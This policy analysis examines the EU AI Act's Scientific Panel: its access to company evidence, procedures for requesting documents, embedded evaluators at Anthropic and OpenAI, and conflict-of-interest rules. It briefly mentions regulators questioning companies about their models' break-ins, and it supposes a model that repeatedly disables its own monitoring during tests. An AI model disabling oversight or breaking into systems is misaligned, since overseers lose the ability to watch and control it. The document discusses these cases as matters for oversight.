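The Scientific Panel probably does not need to write a full annual assessment. Its sixty members have other jobs and would spend much of their time on it, and they can already cite two international reports for general background. Those reports are less useful for comparing models, so the panel could advise the AI Office to run the same tests on the leading models every three months and publish the results as a table. The table could come out within days of the last test because there would be no summary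 to negotiate.

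## What the panel can see of evidence held by AI companies

Regular tests would show what released models can do, but AI companies hold most of the other evidence about their models. The Scientific Panel has a right to see only public information. It can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider, but at most three members may read them. Members who start an alert on their own initiative might not be able to ask for documents.

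### Who controls the evidence

| Evidence | Who controls it | What the panel can see by right |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Its authors | All of it |
| System cards and public risk reports | The company | The public version |
| Safety reports under the Code of Practice | The company and the AI Office | Only what the company publishes |
| Serious-incident reports | The company and the AI Office | Nothing |
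| Outside evaluators' findings | The evaluator, on terms agreed with the company | Whatever the evaluator publishes |
| Internal data on unreleased models | The company | Nothing |

A system card is a document a company publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. The company largely decides how much detail to include, and the public version of a safety document can give a different impression from the private one.

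In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which the nonprofit evaluator METR was able to read. The private version put the central estimate of the speedup at just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

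The AI Office receives more than the public does. Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, or comply another way. Signatories give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they manage systemic risk, and a report on each model that carries such risk. The framework must set out who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The framework is useful background, but the model reports would help the panel more because an alert concerns one model. Serious-incident reports would probably help most, because they describe things that have already gone wrong.

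The rules do not require the AI Office to show any of these reports to the panel. The only access procedure in the European Commission's implementing regulation covers documents that the Commission requests from a provider because the panel asked for them. Under a literal reading, a member who wanted an incident report already in the AI Office's files would have to ask the Office to request it from the company again. The Office could probably avoid this by choosing to share the report with members whose advice it wants, since all 60 panel members have signed confidentiality declarations.

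The panel may also be unable to read companies' answers to the Commission's own questions. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The European Commission says the panel contributed questions to these requests. But if the Commission asked those questions for its own purposes, the regulation gives the panel no right to read the answers.

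Panel members can still gather evidence themselves, and Article 90 allows them to include it in an alert. They can test released models, interview researchers and listen to employees who come to them. The AI Office has a whistleblower tool, but reports made through it go to the Office, not the panel. Data on unreleased models is the hardest to get. The Act may not cover these models, so it is unclear how much of this data even the Commission could demand.

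### Asking the Commission for company documents

Article 91(3) of the Act allows the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel makes a "duly substantiated" request. The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)". That reference is a drafting mistake, since Article 68(2) covers how the Commission selects experts, and the tasks are in Article 68(3). The July 2026 amendments did not correct it, but the implementing regulation refers to the correct paragraph.

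Under Articles 15 to 17 of that regulation, the request must come from a rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a given task, and at least a third of the panel (20 of the 60 members) must authorise it. As with alerts, the threshold is a share of the whole membership, but 20 is much easier to reach than the 31 needed for an alert, and a determined minority could do it.

The rapporteur must then demonstrate that a refusal "will prevent" them from carrying out the task, and that the request covers no more material than the task needs. A sensible reading is that the task includes finding out whether a suspected danger is real, which the rapporteur often cannot do from public evidence alone. A stricter reading would make these conditions hard to meet, because the rapporteur could write the alert without the documents if public evidence already gave the panel reason to suspect a danger, and would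 otherwise struggle to say which documents are necessary.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete request to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate. As with an alert, the Office can restart that deadline by asking for more information. If it finds the request justified, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to send the request, but does not have to. If not, it must give the panel its reasons.

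The Office also has to consider trade secrets and confidential business information. EU law defines a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A new training method would often qualify. A test showing that a model can break into a water utility fits the definition less well. A company could still call it confidential business information, which the regulation protects but does not define. The Office has to weigh either kind of secrecy against the panel's need for the information, so a trade secret is not an automatic reason to refuse.

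Training compute is the figure that the panel is most likely to want for a classification alert, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about compute and training as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. The Commission should already have the figure if the provider has notified it as the Act requires, so the panel would need it most when the provider has not done so.

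If the Commission sends the request, it sets a deadline by which the company must answer. The rapporteur then signs a declaration to use the documents only for the stated purpose and explains how the documents will be kept confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it sees "reasonably foreseeable risks" to data security or confidentiality. The regulation does not require it to give reasons.

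Security is a fair concern. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A professor with a university laptop may be an easier target than an organisation that regularly handles company secrets, so the AI Office has good reason to provide the secure equipment itself.

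The procedure is also slow for an alert. In the invented example of January 2027, three members became suspicious on 18 January and the panel sent its alert on 9 February. Suppose they had asked for the company's own tests first. If the Commission appointed a rapporteur within a week and 20 members authorised the request a week later, the AI Office would have until 15 February to decide. With three weeks for the company to reply and two days to arrange access, the rapporteur would start reading on 10 March, 29 days after the panel sent its alert in the original example.

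If a danger is urgent, the panel would do better to send the alert first and let the Commission request the documents itself. The panel can do this because an alert requires only "reason to suspect" a risk.

### Three readers and 31 votes

Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the documents, and only for a limited time, which the AI Office can extend. An alert needs the votes of 31 members, so even if all three readers support it, at least 28 votes must come from members who have not read the documents.

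Panel members who have read the documents cannot describe them to the rest of the panel, because members must not divulge confidential information they acquire through their work, and the regulation makes no exception for colleagues. The AI Office already has the documents, so the final alert could safely quote them. But members have to read a draft before they vote on it. The drafters would presumably have to circulate a version without the confidential material, and a careful scientist might hesitate to sign it.

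The other members should give the three readers' shared recommendation less weight than three independent ones, because all three read the same documents, and a misleading set could mislead them all. Suppose a member thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the readers recommend an alert. Suppose also that people who read such documents would recommend an alert 90% of the time if the model was dangerous and 10% of the time if it was not. If the member treats the three readers as one source, the chance rises to 69%. If they had reached the same view from three independent sets of evidence, each that reliable, it would rise to 99.5%.

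Sixty-nine per cent is still far more than "reason to suspect" requires, so it can be reasonable for a member to vote on trust, provided they believe that the readers are competent and would have spoken up if the documents were reassuring. That is easier to believe if one of the three readers doubted the danger beforehand. The Commission appoints members to tasks in consultation with the chair, and could choose a sceptic as one of the contributors.

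### When members start an alert themselves

Members who start an alert on their own initiative have no clear right to request company documents for it, because Article 15 allows only an appointed rapporteur to make a request.

Under Article 7, the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task, in consultation with the chair, but Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat. Either way, the AI Office influences the appointment. If nobody appoints a rapporteur, the members cannot make a request, even if all 60 support it.

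This would also leave less of a record than a refusal, because the AI Office's duties to explain a refusal and to report requests to the AI Board do not apply to a request that the members were unable to make. The Office could therefore keep the panel from seeing a company's documents without refusing to obtain them, perhaps by answering an email slowly.

Lawyers could argue for a more generous reading, under which the Commission should appoint a rapporteur whenever a third of the members want documents for an alert. An implementing regulation is supposed to give effect to a power in the Act, not take it away, and Article 91(3) of the Act refers to a request "from the scientific panel" without mentioning a rapporteur. Alerting the AI Office is also one of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), and according to the recitals of the implementing regulation, the request procedure is there to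 help the panel perform those tasks.

Appointing rapporteurs in advance would be simpler. In November 2026, the panel began to plan its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control. If each area had a standing rapporteur, members drafting an alert about hacking could go straight to the cyber risk rapporteur and start looking for 20 supporters. Somebody on the panel could then read the documents, though the drafters could not unless they were also contributors.

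### What is lost when others cannot check

If the panel followed the IPCC's rule that reviewers can see unpublished sources, most company documents could not support an alert. That would be too strict for a warning, but the rule is useful because a second reader can catch an error, notice that a source does not support the sentence citing it, or find an explanation the authors missed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence a company can withhold from readers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most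 informative in reaching them. The company said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

Outsiders can still examine part of the case. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's analysis of benchmark scores. On Anthropic's own index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Readers trying to decide between these explanations would probably want to see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

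METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions matter more, because a second reader is most useful when competent people may disagree about what the evidence means.

METR did tell readers what was missing. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR also tried to mark conclusions that relied on non-public evidence. In an alert, the panel could likewise say what evidence was missing and mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence, without revealing any secrets. Members who had not read the documents would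 then know which claims they were taking on trust.

### Ways to let more people check

The simplest remedy is a secure reading room, where more members could read the documents but not take them away. The Commission has already created something similar for companies that face fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) normally gives a company's outside lawyers and technical experts access to the full, unredacted case file. They must keep the contents confidential, even from the company that hired them, and the Commission can require them to read the documents on its premises. The regulation has applied since 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

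The Commission accepts that supervised outsiders can handle the file, even though it may contain other companies' secrets. It gives them access because an accused company has a right to defend itself. That legal reason does not apply to the panel, but the practical risk is similar. A reading room for the whole panel would require a change to the 2025 regulation, because Article 17 allows only the rapporteur and contributors access. The Commission could propose this change itself, with the approval of a committee of national representatives.

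Until then, the three readers could write a summary that leaves out the confidential parts. In the invented water-utility case, they might write that "the company's tests found the same weakness, with a similar success rate". This would give voters what they need without revealing how the company built the model. Somebody has to check the summary for secrets, but the company would be tempted to remove embarrassing facts too. The AI Office should therefore make the final decision and tell the voters if it has cut anything. A summary will not always work, because METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

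Third, the Commission could order its own tests, so that the panel depends less on the company's account. Under the 2026 regulation, it can request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the evaluators tried. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without the open call it would normally need for other experts.

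This is better evidence than a company document because the evaluators choose the tests. But evaluators must protect the sensitive information they receive, so the other panel members may still have to vote without seeing the details. The Commission can also remove a member from a panel task if it decides that their work as an evaluator would compromise their independence. The person who knows most about a model might then be unable to help draft the alert.

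The Commission can investigate systemic risks without an alert, but the Act describes an alert as a particular reason to do so. If the Commission waits for one, panel members will have to form a suspicion without its powerful tests, which can then only confirm or refute it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture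 as evaluators. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, while Transluce and Goodfire build tools to understand what happens inside them. All four work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

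| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| **Publication** | No company veto | Independent |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| **Delay** | No announced right to request one | OpenAI can request one |

Before Anthropic announced the details, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company to be a real check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

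This last objection is the strongest, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if nobody makes a threat. In METR's favour, it took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It also published a less reassuring view of the early warning threshold than Anthropic had. One such finding is encouraging, but it does not show what METR would do if a finding might stop a product launch.

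The criticism about staffing applies even more to the Scientific Panel. Bot Mutiny puts METR's effort on the October assessment at the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff over 11 weeks, or around 28 person-weeks. The team also held about 15 interviews. Three panel members who each spared one day a week for a month would have 12 working days between them. Even with perfect access, they could hardly learn as much as an embedded team, so the panel has good reason to use evaluators' findings.

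### Could an evaluator's finding support an alert?

An alert can include any information the panel considers relevant, and Article 90 does not require members to have seen the underlying data. A published finding from an embedded evaluator could therefore give them reason to suspect a danger, though how strong that reason is would depend on the subject of the finding.

METR's October assessment would be a poor basis for an alert because it concerns the pace of progress at a company, not a "concrete identifiable risk" from one model, and METR had judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low. The panel could use it in ordinary advice to the AI Office. If Apollo Research reported that a particular model on sale in the EU had repeatedly disabled its own monitoring during tests, that would be specific enough to justify an alert, even with the method redacted, provided the panel could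 explain how the behaviour might cause harm across the Union.

The panel should treat such a report as one source, however many people signed it, and try to repeat the test on the public version of the model. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic agreement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If members can reproduce the behaviour, they no longer have to rely on evidence that only the company and its evaluator have seen.

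A redacted report can also help the panel get company documents. A rapporteur usually has to guess what a company has, which makes it hard to show that a request is no broader than necessary. With a table like METR's, which lists the evidence behind a conclusion and what readers cannot see, the rapporteur would know what to ask for. The AI Office could still refuse the request, but calling it vague would be harder.

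Delays are a bigger problem for alerts than redactions. If an evaluator found a danger and agreed to OpenAI's request to wait 30 days before publishing, the panel would learn of it a month late. Since some panel members also work for evaluators, a member might already know of the danger but be unable to tell the others. Access agreements should let evaluators report an urgent danger to the AI Office immediately and in full, whatever they have agreed about publication. The Office could then warn the panel's chair while the company and the evaluator argued about what to publish.

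## Who sits on the panel and who could influence it

The European Commission chose all 60 members of the Scientific Panel and can dismiss them or decline to renew their terms. Its rules bar people who work for AI companies, but members may have worked for one before, own shares in one or work for an organisation that deals with one. National governments have less influence over the members than one might expect from the nationality quotas.

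### How the Commission filled the seats

Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, as well as expertise in at least one of eight fields, from model evaluation to the measurement of compute. They sent a CV, a motivation letter and a declaration of interests. Hundreds of people applied, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* by Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament. The Commission announced its choice eight and a half months after the application deadline.

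Qualified candidates who were not selected go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members it dismisses. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that a new call for candidates would reach people who had gained experience or become available since the first one. The final rules allow a new call only "where necessary".

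The national quotas, of one to three members per country, produced the following mix, according to the names and nationalities that the European Commission lists:

| Nationality | Members |
|---|---|
| Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden (three each) | 21 |
| Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania (two each) | 12 |
| The other 14 EU countries (one each) | 14 |
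| Iceland and Norway (one each) | 2 |
| Other countries | 11 |

The first four rows total 49 members, one more than the required four-fifths. The other 11 members include two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Members' nationalities do not reliably show where they work. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the appointment of three researchers, who count as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Three members from one research centre at the University of Cambridge count towards the European quota because they are Irish, Italian and Spanish. Mantas Mazeika, a Lithuanian, works for the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, according to its *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

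The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the Cambridge academics, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) describes these posts as no longer needing the Commission's endorsement, but under Article 5 of the regulation the Commission still appoints both after the panel's recommendation. The chair has a say in hearings and in who gets which task.

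### What the ban on company ties leaves out

The Commission weakened its conflict-of-interest rule between the draft and the final regulation. The October 2024 draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider, as quoted in the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) paper *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). ICCL also wanted to make anyone who declared a conflict ineligible. The final text bans only jobs and contracts with a provider "which could affect their independence".

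| Tie to a provider | Did the draft forbid it? | Does the final rule forbid it? | Must candidates declare it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job or contract | Yes | Yes, if it could affect independence | Yes |
| Past job | Not expressly | No | Yes, for the last five years |
| Research grant | Probably | Only if it involves a contract with the member | Yes, for the last five years |
| Shares | Yes | Not expressly | Yes, above €10,000 in one company |
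| Support for the member's research organisation | Unclear | Not expressly | Yes, for the last five years |

The words "which could affect their independence" are a loophole, but without them the rule would cover anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, since that is a contract with a provider. It could also cover professors whose university releases an AI system under its own name, because the university can then be a provider and they are its employees. The call for candidates left those words out, so on paper it was stricter than the regulation it was meant to apply.

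A more important gap is that the rules set no waiting period between leaving a provider and joining the panel, or between leaving the panel and joining a provider. Miles Brundage, one of the two American members, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. His experience gives the panel someone who knows how a leading AI company makes decisions, and former employees can be among a company's toughest critics as well as sympathetic to it. But a member who hopes to work for an AI company later has a reason to go easy on it while on the panel. Members must report upcoming activities that change their declared interests, which would presumably cover a signed job offer but not the hope of getting one.

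The threshold for shares applies to each company separately, so a member could own €9,000 of shares in each of five AI companies, €45,000 in total, and answer "no" to the question about investments. A general question at the end of the form covers anything else that could seem to undermine independence, but it relies on the candidate's judgement.

Money can also reach experts through donors. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* noted that the UN panel had named its funders, three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, but had not explained how it managed their influence. The EU pays for the Scientific Panel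 itself, so donors could reach it only through members' employers. Candidates must declare any support their research organisation receives from a body with an interest in the field. This should include support from a foundation that invests in AI companies, if the candidate knows about the investment.

Declarations are public, but the Commission asks search engines not to show them and commits to publishing them only while the expert is a member. Someone investigating a missed warning in 2030 might need an old copy to see what each member had declared. The Commission also doesn't have to publish its assessment of each declaration, so readers can see that a member once took a company's grant but not why officials decided it was harmless.

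### Members who come from evaluators

Organisations that test models for AI companies are a harder case. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded one, Apollo Research, where Charlotte Stix has worked, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at another, METR. Zenner wanted people like them on the panel because independent evaluators have direct experience of finding dangerous capabilities from outside the leading companies.

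The ban applies to an expert's own job and contracts, so it may not cover employees of an evaluator that has an agreement with OpenAI, even though their employer depends on OpenAI for access. They should still declare the arrangement, since the form covers non-monetary support for a member's research organisation. Free use of a company's models, which METR accepted for its October assessment of Anthropic, fits that description. OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors in November, five months after the panel's appointment, so any member then employed by one of the four should have updated their declaration.

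The form's first question is confusing. It covers paid work only for a "legal entity", defined mainly as a commercial business, but it covers unpaid posts in a legal entity "or other body", which includes nonprofits and governments. Taken literally, it would require a candidate to declare volunteering for a nonprofit evaluator but not a salaried job there. The published CV should still show the salaried job.

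An evaluator's staff may hesitate to support an alert if they could lose access to the next model as a result. They may also be keen to support one that confirms their own findings, since evaluators build their reputations by discovering dangers. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office has held a workshop on how independent outside evaluators need to be, so officials are at least aware of the problem.

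### Abstaining can protect the company

Candidates who declare an interest can still be appointed. European Commission officials review the declaration and, if they find a conflict, can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions. The Commission lists exclusion from meetings, drafting and votes among the possible restrictions.

A qualified alert needs 31 votes however many members abstain, so excluding members with a conflict doesn't work as it does in most committees, where the others decide without them. If 12 members had research grants from a provider and had to abstain, 31 of the other 48 would have to support the alert, or 65%. If the 12 voted and only three of them supported it, 28 of the others would have to, or 58%. Excluding the 12 therefore helps the provider unless all of them would have opposed the alert.

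So a company could prevent alerts by funding enough of the experts, even without persuading any of them, because the conflict rules, if honestly enforced, would keep them out of the vote. There is no sign that any company has tried this. It would be expensive, and the vote might never take place. But ordinary research funding could have the same effect by accident.

Excluding members makes more sense when their ties might lead them to support an alert, for example if they are funded by a competitor of the provider. In both cases, it would be better to base the required majority only on the members who are allowed to vote. With 12 excluded, an alert would need 25 of 48 votes. The Commission would probably have to amend Article 18 of its regulation to make this change.

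### Whether conflict rules work

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has long required its scientific experts to declare their interests. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory checked those declarations against its own criteria and counted 59% of EFSA's panel experts as having financial conflicts of interest in 2013, and 46% in 2017. EFSA's criteria were narrower, so many of these experts had followed its rules. This suggests that a panel can require declarations and still have many experts with ties to industry. The figures don't show how often those ties changed a scientific opinion.

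If members of the Scientific Panel had conflicts of interest at the 2017 rate, 28 of the 60 would have one. If all 28 had to abstain from the same vote, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 32 votes. In practice, the conflicts would involve different companies, so far fewer members would have to abstain from any one alert.

AI research also depends heavily on industry money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Among computer scientists at four leading North American universities, more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from such companies. Professors at European universities may have fewer of these ties, but they very likely have some.

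ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission, cites that study and quotes the former US workplace safety regulator David Michaels: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The letter also gives a legal reason for strict rules. In March 2024, in *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, a company won a challenge in the EU's highest court over the impartiality of the experts behind a decision on a medicine. An AI company facing a restriction could similarly challenge the panel's impartiality. The challenge would be harder to win, because an alert only prompts the Commission to make its own assessment, but it could still delay a measure for months.

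### The case against strict exclusion

Zenner responds that the best AI researchers often have some contact with industry, through grants, policy work or contracts to look for flaws in models. He thinks this need not be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the panel as a whole is impartial. ICCL thinks the Commission could easily fill the panel with academics who have no conflicts of interest, since it already funds many of the best. If it could not, ICCL would put the experts with conflicts on the Advisory Forum instead.

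Zenner is probably right about expertise, because knowledge of the most advanced models is concentrated in the companies that build them and the few organisations with access to them. A panel that excluded everyone who had dealt with those companies would find it harder to tell a real danger from a misleading test result. It would also have to rely more on what the companies publish, which would give them another way to influence it.

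But the argument about group impartiality works better for votes than for smaller tasks. On a panel of 60, the other members can outvote a few who have conflicts of interest. When a rapporteur and two contributors handle a task, the rest of the panel can't check their judgment, because no other member may read the company documents they obtain. If one of the three works for an evaluator that needs the company's goodwill, a third of the people who see the evidence have a reason to interpret it in the company's favor.

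The sensible compromise is to let experts with ties to a company sit on the panel, but not act as rapporteur or contributor in a case about that company. They could still answer the drafters' technical questions in writing. Under the regulation, the Commission must already consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, so it could adopt this practice without changing any rule.

The IPCC's 2011 conflict-of-interest policy applies to current interests that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. A strongly held scientific view doesn't count as a conflict if the person does not stand to gain from it. Someone with a conflict that cannot be resolved should not normally be an author, but the IPCC can make an exception if the person would make a unique contribution and the conflict can be managed. It must then publish the conflict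 and its reasons for the exception.

That last requirement is the part most worth copying, because it would let the panel keep an evaluator with rare expertise while showing outsiders what the Commission had accepted and why. The policy's origin is less useful as a model. According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the IPCC's member governments decide its conflict-of-interest procedures, whereas the Commission both wrote and applies the Scientific Panel's rules. In both cases, the experts may need to criticise the body that controls the rules.

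### The Commission's hold over its advisers

The secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, has a say in the rules of procedure and monitors whether members follow them. It also identifies and manages conflicts of interest, so AI Office officials could restrict a member's part in an alert addressed to their own office. They might have good reasons, but outsiders would find those reasons hard to check.

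Under the European Commission's regulation, an expert can lose their seat on the panel for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call for candidates adds another ground, being "no longer capable of contributing effectively", which could cover someone who never attends meetings or someone whom officials find difficult. The regulation is the binding text and doesn't include this ground, so a member dismissed on it would have a good argument against the decision. The regulation also doesn't provide for a hearing or appeal, although EU law gives people a general right to be heard before an authority takes a decision against them.

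Dismissing members would also be a clumsy way to stop an alert. If 31 of 60 members supported one and the Commission dismissed one of them, the other 30 would still be a majority of the remaining 59. The Commission would have to dismiss two supporters, leaving exactly half (29 of 58), or dismiss one and quickly appoint a replacement who disagreed. The panel's membership is public, so somebody would notice the change.

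The Commission can also influence members more subtly, through its power to renew their terms. All 60 terms end around June 2028, and the regulation neither sets criteria for renewal nor requires the Commission to explain a refusal. A member who wants a second term might avoid annoying the officials who decide. This is a weak threat to an established professor, who would mainly lose some extra work, but it may matter more to a younger researcher whose career benefits from the title. Longer terms without renewal would remove the incentive, but the panel would lose experienced members sooner.

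Pay affects what members do with their time. Tasks that the AI Office requests come with deadlines and a fee for the rapporteur and contributors, while an alert that members start themselves has no deadline or fee. If three members each spend ten days preparing an alert, they do 30 days of unpaid work for the Commission, which may find the alert inconvenient.

IPCC authors also work for free, but they usually get a prominent publication and recognition from their employers. Someone who writes an alert may get neither, since the alert could remain confidential. Most people who join such a panel care about the risks and would write an urgent alert anyway. The lack of pay is more likely to discourage slow preliminary work, such as testing ten models to find one with a problem.

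The AI Office could fix this without new legislation by making a general request for members to look for systemic risks and paying those it appoints to lead the work. It should pay them by the day, regardless of what they find, because paying per alert would reward false alarms. The drawback is that the Office would choose which members to pay for this work.

The AI Office and the panel's members both contribute to the agenda for ordinary work. At the November 2026 meeting, the Office presented the priorities for which it needs scientific advice, and the European Commission reports that members could propose topics "for discussion with the AI Office". This is a reasonable way to run an advisory body, but part-time experts could spend nearly all their hours on the Office's questions and have little time to prepare alerts, even if no one discouraged them from doing so.

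A company that cannot place anyone on the panel has other ways to reach the Commission. A few days after the panel's appointment, *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, had been chosen to advise the Commission on industrial uses of AI. Snabe's role is separate from the panel and does not involve alerts. But even the strictest conflict-of-interest rules for panel members would not limit who else advises the Commission, which receives their alerts.

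### What governments get from the quotas

The Commission needed the member states' approval for its regulation, and according to Zenner, they used this to insist on national quotas. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would have an expert in the most advanced AI, and urged the Commission to use the exception that lets it leave a seat empty. The final list has at least one national of every EU country, but none from Liechtenstein.

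The quotas could reduce the panel's expertise, though nobody outside the Commission can compare the members with the candidates it rejected. The quotas also limit any one country's influence. Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta but only three times as many members. The seven countries with three members have a combined 21 votes, and an alert needs 31.

A government that wanted to protect a national company could therefore influence at most three votes through its own citizens. The number is probably lower, because many members work abroad, where their home government has little to offer them or threaten them with.

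Governments had more influence before the appointments. Candidates could include a statement from a national public authority vouching for their expertise. Such a statement might decide who got the seat in a small country with two or three strong applicants, though it would hardly matter in a large country with dozens. Zenner warned the Commission not to "blindly trust" these recommendations.

The rules are also much less strict about members who work for governments. A member cannot work for an AI company but can work for a ministry or a state research institute. This difference is defensible because governments don't usually sell AI models. It is harder to defend if a government has invested in a national AI company or is counting on one to reduce its dependence on American technology.

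### The same scientists on several panels

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, is a member of the Scientific Panel. He is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer AI, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Several other people from Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, contributed to the UN panel's first report.

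There are good reasons for Bengio to sit on all three panels. He is the world's most cited computer scientist, and any panel that left him out would have to explain why. He can also save time by telling one panel what another has already examined, and he has only one of the 60 votes on an alert.

When the panels cite each other, their conclusions can look more independent than they are. Suppose an alert cites the UN panel's brief and the International AI Safety Report to support a claim about loss of control. A reader at the AI Office might think that three separate groups of scientists had reached the same conclusion. This is partly true, because the groups are large and most of their members differ, but the same person helped lead two of them and voted in the third. The alert should name any panel member who also worked on a report it relies on.

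Other connections are less visible. Ten members, a sixth of the panel, belong to the European research network ELLIS (2026). The panel also includes two former and three current members of the Cambridge centre. Even if the two groups did not overlap and everyone in them voted together, they would provide only 15 of the 31 votes needed. Researchers in the same network also often disagree. A more realistic worry is that they learn about new dangers from the same seminars and find the same tests convincing.

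The call for candidates may have strengthened shared assumptions. Its list of relevant expertise included loss of control, deceptive behaviour, self-replication and recursive self-improvement. Recruiting people who study these risks makes sense, but they are more likely to think the risks are serious. A good computer scientist who considers the risks exaggerated may never have published on them. The list also covered discrimination, fundamental rights and the economic effects of AI, and the panel includes legal scholars and ethicists, so its members do not all belong to one school of thought.

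A declaration of interests reveals little of this. Candidates had to state whether they had held a position in which they "defended an opinion" in the field, and whether they had voted on another scientific advisory body in the past five years. The first question could apply to advocates of stricter rules as well as industry lobbyists. When officials assess the answers, they should distinguish opinions from interests, as the IPCC does, because a rule that treated firm opinions as conflicts would exclude many of the people who have thought hardest about the subject.

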